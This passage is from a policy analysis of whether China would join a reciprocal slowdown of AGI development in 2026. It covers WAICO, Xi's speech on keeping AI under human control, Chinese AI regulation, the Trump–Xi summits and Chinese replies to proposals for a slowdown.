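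One of WAICO's four stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively and promote safe and trustworthy AI, but little in the agreement's list of activities concerns safety. WAICO will match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, support capacity-building, coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint scientific work and an open-source ecosystem, promote global governance alongside the UN, and work with other international bodies. The list does not include testing advanced models, inspecting data centers or setting limits on training. WAICO's scope also excludes military AI.

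WAICO's members could extend its authority to coordinate rules and standards to dangerous models. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules. Its Council decides by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Other members could therefore outvote China, which had wanted consensus alone in the 2023 Initiative. With 29 members, a quorum would be 20. Magliveras puts the smallest winning vote at 13, though two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14.

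Such a majority seems unlikely to vote to slow AGI, because most members joined to obtain AI and few if any besides China have companies near the frontier. An organization without the United States also could not run a reciprocal slowdown between the two leading countries, although it might help bring other states into one later.

A treaty is a firmer commitment than a declaration. China was the first member to ratify this one. Its legislature did so on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect. Members must pay annual contributions and may leave with at least a year's notice.

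China has accepted some real obligations on membership and money, but none on its own AI development. Even a government determined to reach AGI first would have had good reason to found WAICO, which gives China a headquarters, friendly votes and a channel for spreading Chinese technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

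### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The day after the signing, Xi opened the WAIC in person for the first time. His speech is the most authoritative Chinese text on AI risk so far. In the English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

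Xi also talked a great deal about growth in the same speech. He told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" and to encourage open source, and he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years. Right after the passage on human control, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". This is China's usual objection to American technology restrictions, though Beijing could also direct it at limits on AI that other governments justify on safety grounds. Describing China's own policy, Xi said that safety rules would let "this fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability", which, like Ding's comparison to brakes, presents safety as a way to support fast development.

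Stanford's DigiChina project asked several specialists what the speech meant. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says that "loss of control" is more specific than the familiar "controllable". She knows of no earlier occasion when Xi applied it to AI in particular, though in January he had used it about future technologies in general.

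Arcesati is not convinced that Xi meant the same thing by human control as AI safety researchers do. Those researchers worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which might indicate concern about flaws in how models work. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. A government with that concern might restrict chatbots in schools without restricting AGI research.

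Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing's position has changed because Chinese AI has improved. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Lu argues that as the models approach the frontier, China's leaders gain more from showing that they share international concerns, especially in countries where they hope people will adopt Chinese AI. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

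By July 2026 China was much closer to the frontier, yet its leader was saying more about loss of control than before, contrary to what the skeptic on the Effective Altruism Forum had predicted. This is weak evidence that China would be willing to slow, because Lu's commercial explanation accounts for it equally well. It is better evidence that the skeptic's account was too simple.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China still expects Beijing to regulate and compete at the same time. She predicted more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. She also thinks Beijing will be slow to give up open source, because the popularity of free Chinese models gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She thinks WAICO serves the same purpose in the Global South.

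Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that American readers are mistaken to treat these texts as messages to them. Policymakers in Washington may dismiss Xi's lines about diversity and fairness, she writes, "but they are not the target audience." In her view, the target audience is governments without leading AI companies of their own. If she is right, much of the speech is about something else, and neither its support for growth nor its caution about risk addressed the question of slowing AGI.

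### Did stricter rules follow?

Schaefer's prediction has partly come true, though some of the work began before the speech. Early in July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might soon change. A few days later, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led effort to build a standard safety test for large models, covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) also ordered work on a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents (智能体应用安全基本要求). All of these measures concern the release or use of AI.

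In October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. The draft would ban some exports connected with malicious code and require companies to register others in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Three months earlier Xi had objected to countries that define national security too broadly.

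Controls on open release could be a costly signal, because they would put at risk the foreign popularity that Schaefer describes. So far the loss looks small. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model for download while the proposal was pending. Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to state television and cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said the controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

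The motive is also uncertain. Arcesati noted in July that talk of restricting open models might reflect real worry about alignment or merely a wish to keep valuable know-how from leaking abroad. The October draft fits the second explanation at least as well, since a model that its developers could not control would be as dangerous in China as overseas.

A plan reported in November is more relevant to slowing AGI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, describes planned safety standards that would cover AI systems from development onward, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control. Officials gave no timetable. If the new standards keep the 2023 rules' exemption for models not offered to the public, a Chinese laboratory could train an AGI for its own use without having to meet them.

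## 2026: the Trump–Xi talks and the question of a joint slowdown

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 (in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November), and AI came up each time. They agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They did not agree to limit how capable either country's AI may become. In the autumn meetings Xi called for human control of AI while Trump argued against restrictions, and this contrast makes Xi's calls hard to interpret.

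### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), but he announced no agenda. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as promising a "protocol" to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". That is fairly narrow, since both countries could follow such a protocol and go on training larger models.

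Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities, seems to have hurried both governments toward talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), says Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later worried that American companies would build such tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, but she also expects it to speed up its own work on AI agents. Building comparable AI would be one obvious remedy if Chinese officials mainly fear being defenseless against American AI.

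AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collected proposals for the talks that Chinese scholars published around the time of the visit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as exchanging methods for testing models and rehearsing AI emergencies. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to extend the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, and listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks the two countries should assess together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported sharing incident reports and evaluation methods if both sides did so. Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" review systems that the United States had defined alone.

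None of these proposals would slow AI development. The scholars don't speak for the government, but they were writing about what the talks could plausibly achieve. Cai's condition would also apply to any reciprocal slowdown. It rules out American inspectors enforcing American rules, but not mutual inspections.

### Washington, September

Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they began only in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

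This arrangement puts AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Trade negotiators could try to satisfy both sides with what Carnegie calls "chips for safety", in which Washington eases its chip controls and Beijing promises stronger safety measures. This would be an odd way to slow AGI, because the chips would help Chinese developers go faster.

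At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The newspaper took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, though out of context the phrase could suggest a freeze. Earlier in the month, Trump had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported.

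Both governments then published the outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarizes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives China's account.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", or "SI" | "Artificial intelligence", or "AI" |
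| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Incidents that would trigger an alert | Not stated | Not stated |

The two versions agree on substance. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the fact sheet does not mean that the two countries opened talks about superintelligence. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, kept writing "AI". Beijing may never have agreed to this, or may not have taken the agreement seriously. Both possibilities are reasons for caution about agreements that only one government describes.

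Xiao had warned in May that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and a quick message through the incident channel could correct the mistake. But two governments racing as fast as they can would want this too, so agreeing to the channel is very weak evidence of willingness to slow. If China used it to tell Washington that a Chinese system had escaped control, that would be stronger evidence, because a government that talked about loss of control only for show would be reluctant to give a rival such embarrassing information.

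For now the channel is mostly a plan. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

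The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions he gave in one television interview. The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The second was that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and the third was that neither side should launch a "major military operation" unless a human is involved. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the other two might not.

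No Chinese text confirming the understanding has come to light, so there is no second version to clarify what the presidents meant. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

If China did agree to what Bessent described, the agreement would go further than the Biden–Xi statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still be a modest concession, because few governments want a machine to start a major military operation by itself, and a commander approving an AI-written plan would count as human involvement. Like the nuclear statement, it would restrict a use of AI without limiting AI development.

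By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place. On 10 or 11 November, Bessent said the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China" and was setting up the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The round was still due on 17 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have tariffs and the trade truce to discuss.

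### Calling for restraint when the other side refuses

A government that intends to race can still call for joint restraint. Its insincerity hurts it only if the other side accepts, because it must then slow down or publicly back out. If there is a 2 percent chance that Washington will accept, the expected harm from an insincere call is one-fiftieth of what it would be if acceptance were certain.

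In 2026 Trump opposed limits on AI before the September summit and again in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Xi could therefore call for human control with little risk that Trump would respond by proposing a verified cap on training. He could also expect some benefit, because the contrast with Trump makes China look responsible to governments worried about AI.

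The American refusal also makes the absence of Chinese concessions in 2026 weaker evidence that China was unwilling to slow down. A Chinese leadership that sincerely wanted a reciprocal slowdown would have had nobody to negotiate it with, and it would have been foolish to open its data centers to inspectors while the United States kept developing AI at full speed.

Those who take Xi at his word can reasonably reply that a government bent on racing did not need to raise loss of control with its rival, and could have spent the summits on chips, tariffs and Taiwan. By raising the subject at the White House, Xi gave Americans who favor a slowdown a statement to quote, and a later president might take him up on it.

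This reply has some force, but it is weaker than it first seems. Xi had already called for human control at the WAIC in July, so repeating the phrase in Washington required almost no further concession from him. A government racing to build AGI would also have a motive to talk about the danger, because doing so might make American laboratories more cautious. The reply would be much stronger if Xi had proposed something specific, such as a capability threshold at which both countries would stop.

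### Chinese answers to proposals for slowing

American companies provided the nearest thing to a direct test. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also scaled back his company's AI development, according to ABC News. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but most Chinese replies focused on his request for chip controls.

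*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Stan describes three researchers' replies in the same newspaper. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

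These objections concern who is proposing a slowdown and on what terms. If the United States wants China's help on the safety of the most advanced models while restricting its access to computing power, Lee asked Castillo and Chan, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Gao Wen's remark in December that "development is paramount" is a broader objection, because it would count against slowing on any terms.

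An analysis from Fudan University discusses the substance of a pause proposal, apparently Anthropic's, under which laboratories in several countries would stop at the same time, subject to effective verification. It concludes that both China and the United States would have to take part. It also discusses how Anthropic has built its reputation for safety, so it treats the proposal partly as corporate positioning.

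Chinese companies have recently talked more openly about AGI. In a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao Qian wrote that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and a co-founder of Z.ai, Tang Jie, had both discussed it in public. She wrote that they stressed long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao presents this as a sign that China and the United States are converging on the importance of safety. It may be, but a company can evaluate its models carefully and still build them as fast as it can.

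Chinese companies can be judged against one promise to stop. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI developers including Z.ai (then Zhipu) committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, but also that compliance was patchy worldwide. It noted that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a detailed framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

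Beijing has not officially said whether it would slow down if the United States did. Guo and the commerce ministry both left the question open in their responses to Amodei. But they were answering a company executive, and the Trump administration has made no such offer.

### Promising signals, bad faith or a different race

MIRI's July 2026 memo is the most compact case for optimism. Of its twelve entries, seven cover statements by Chinese officials or texts that China issued or endorsed, one covers CnAISDA, and four cover individual scholars.

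The starkest warnings come from the scholars. In a panel discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng Yi said that nobody had "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to stop short of superintelligence. Zeng also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, which is the memo's only example of anyone asking developers to slow down.

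MIRI says the statements demonstrate a desire to coordinate on AI, and the official entries support that claim fairly well. They are much weaker evidence of willingness to slow down, because a government can want both shared rules and rapid development. The memo also leaves out the contrary evidence, such as China's absence from the Seoul statement on risk thresholds and the Action Plan's call to build computing infrastructure faster. A list of promising signals can reasonably be one-sided, but it is not enough on its own to estimate China's willingness to slow down.

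Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations takes nearly the opposite view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Before one of the summits, he predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he thinks is the only way to change Beijing's calculations. The summits achieved little, which fits his prediction, but they would have achieved little even if China had been sincere, because Trump did not want limits either.

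Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". On this view, even a Chinese leadership that truly fears losing control of AI might keep developing it.

McGuire and Kreps differ over what would help. If McGuire is right, tighter chip controls should eventually make China more willing to accept limits. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators predict the reverse and agree that more curbs would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. They also claimed that Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the race, much as American skeptics attribute China's interest in restraint to weakness. The angry Chinese replies to Amodei suggest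 that chip controls make cooperation harder to defend in public, but they don't show what Beijing would accept in private if its laboratories ran short of chips.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reject the assumption behind most of this argument, that China was racing to AGI. Events in 2026 provide some support for their view. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies, and leading Chinese AI companies wanted it, but Beijing held up the purchases for fear of depending on American technology, according to the DigiChina forum. In November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders". A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have let the purchases go ahead.

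Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s may have slowed Chinese AI more than any of its diplomatic statements did. But it is poor evidence that China would slow down for safety, because Beijing wanted to build a domestic chip industry that could later support faster development without American permission.

If China is not racing toward AGI now, it might still start once AGI looked close. DeepSeek and Z.ai have publicly expressed interest in AGI, which suggests that some Chinese companies may already have started. An American slowdown might slow China even without an agreement. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. To the extent that Chinese progress depends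 on copying American models, it would slow if those models stopped improving.
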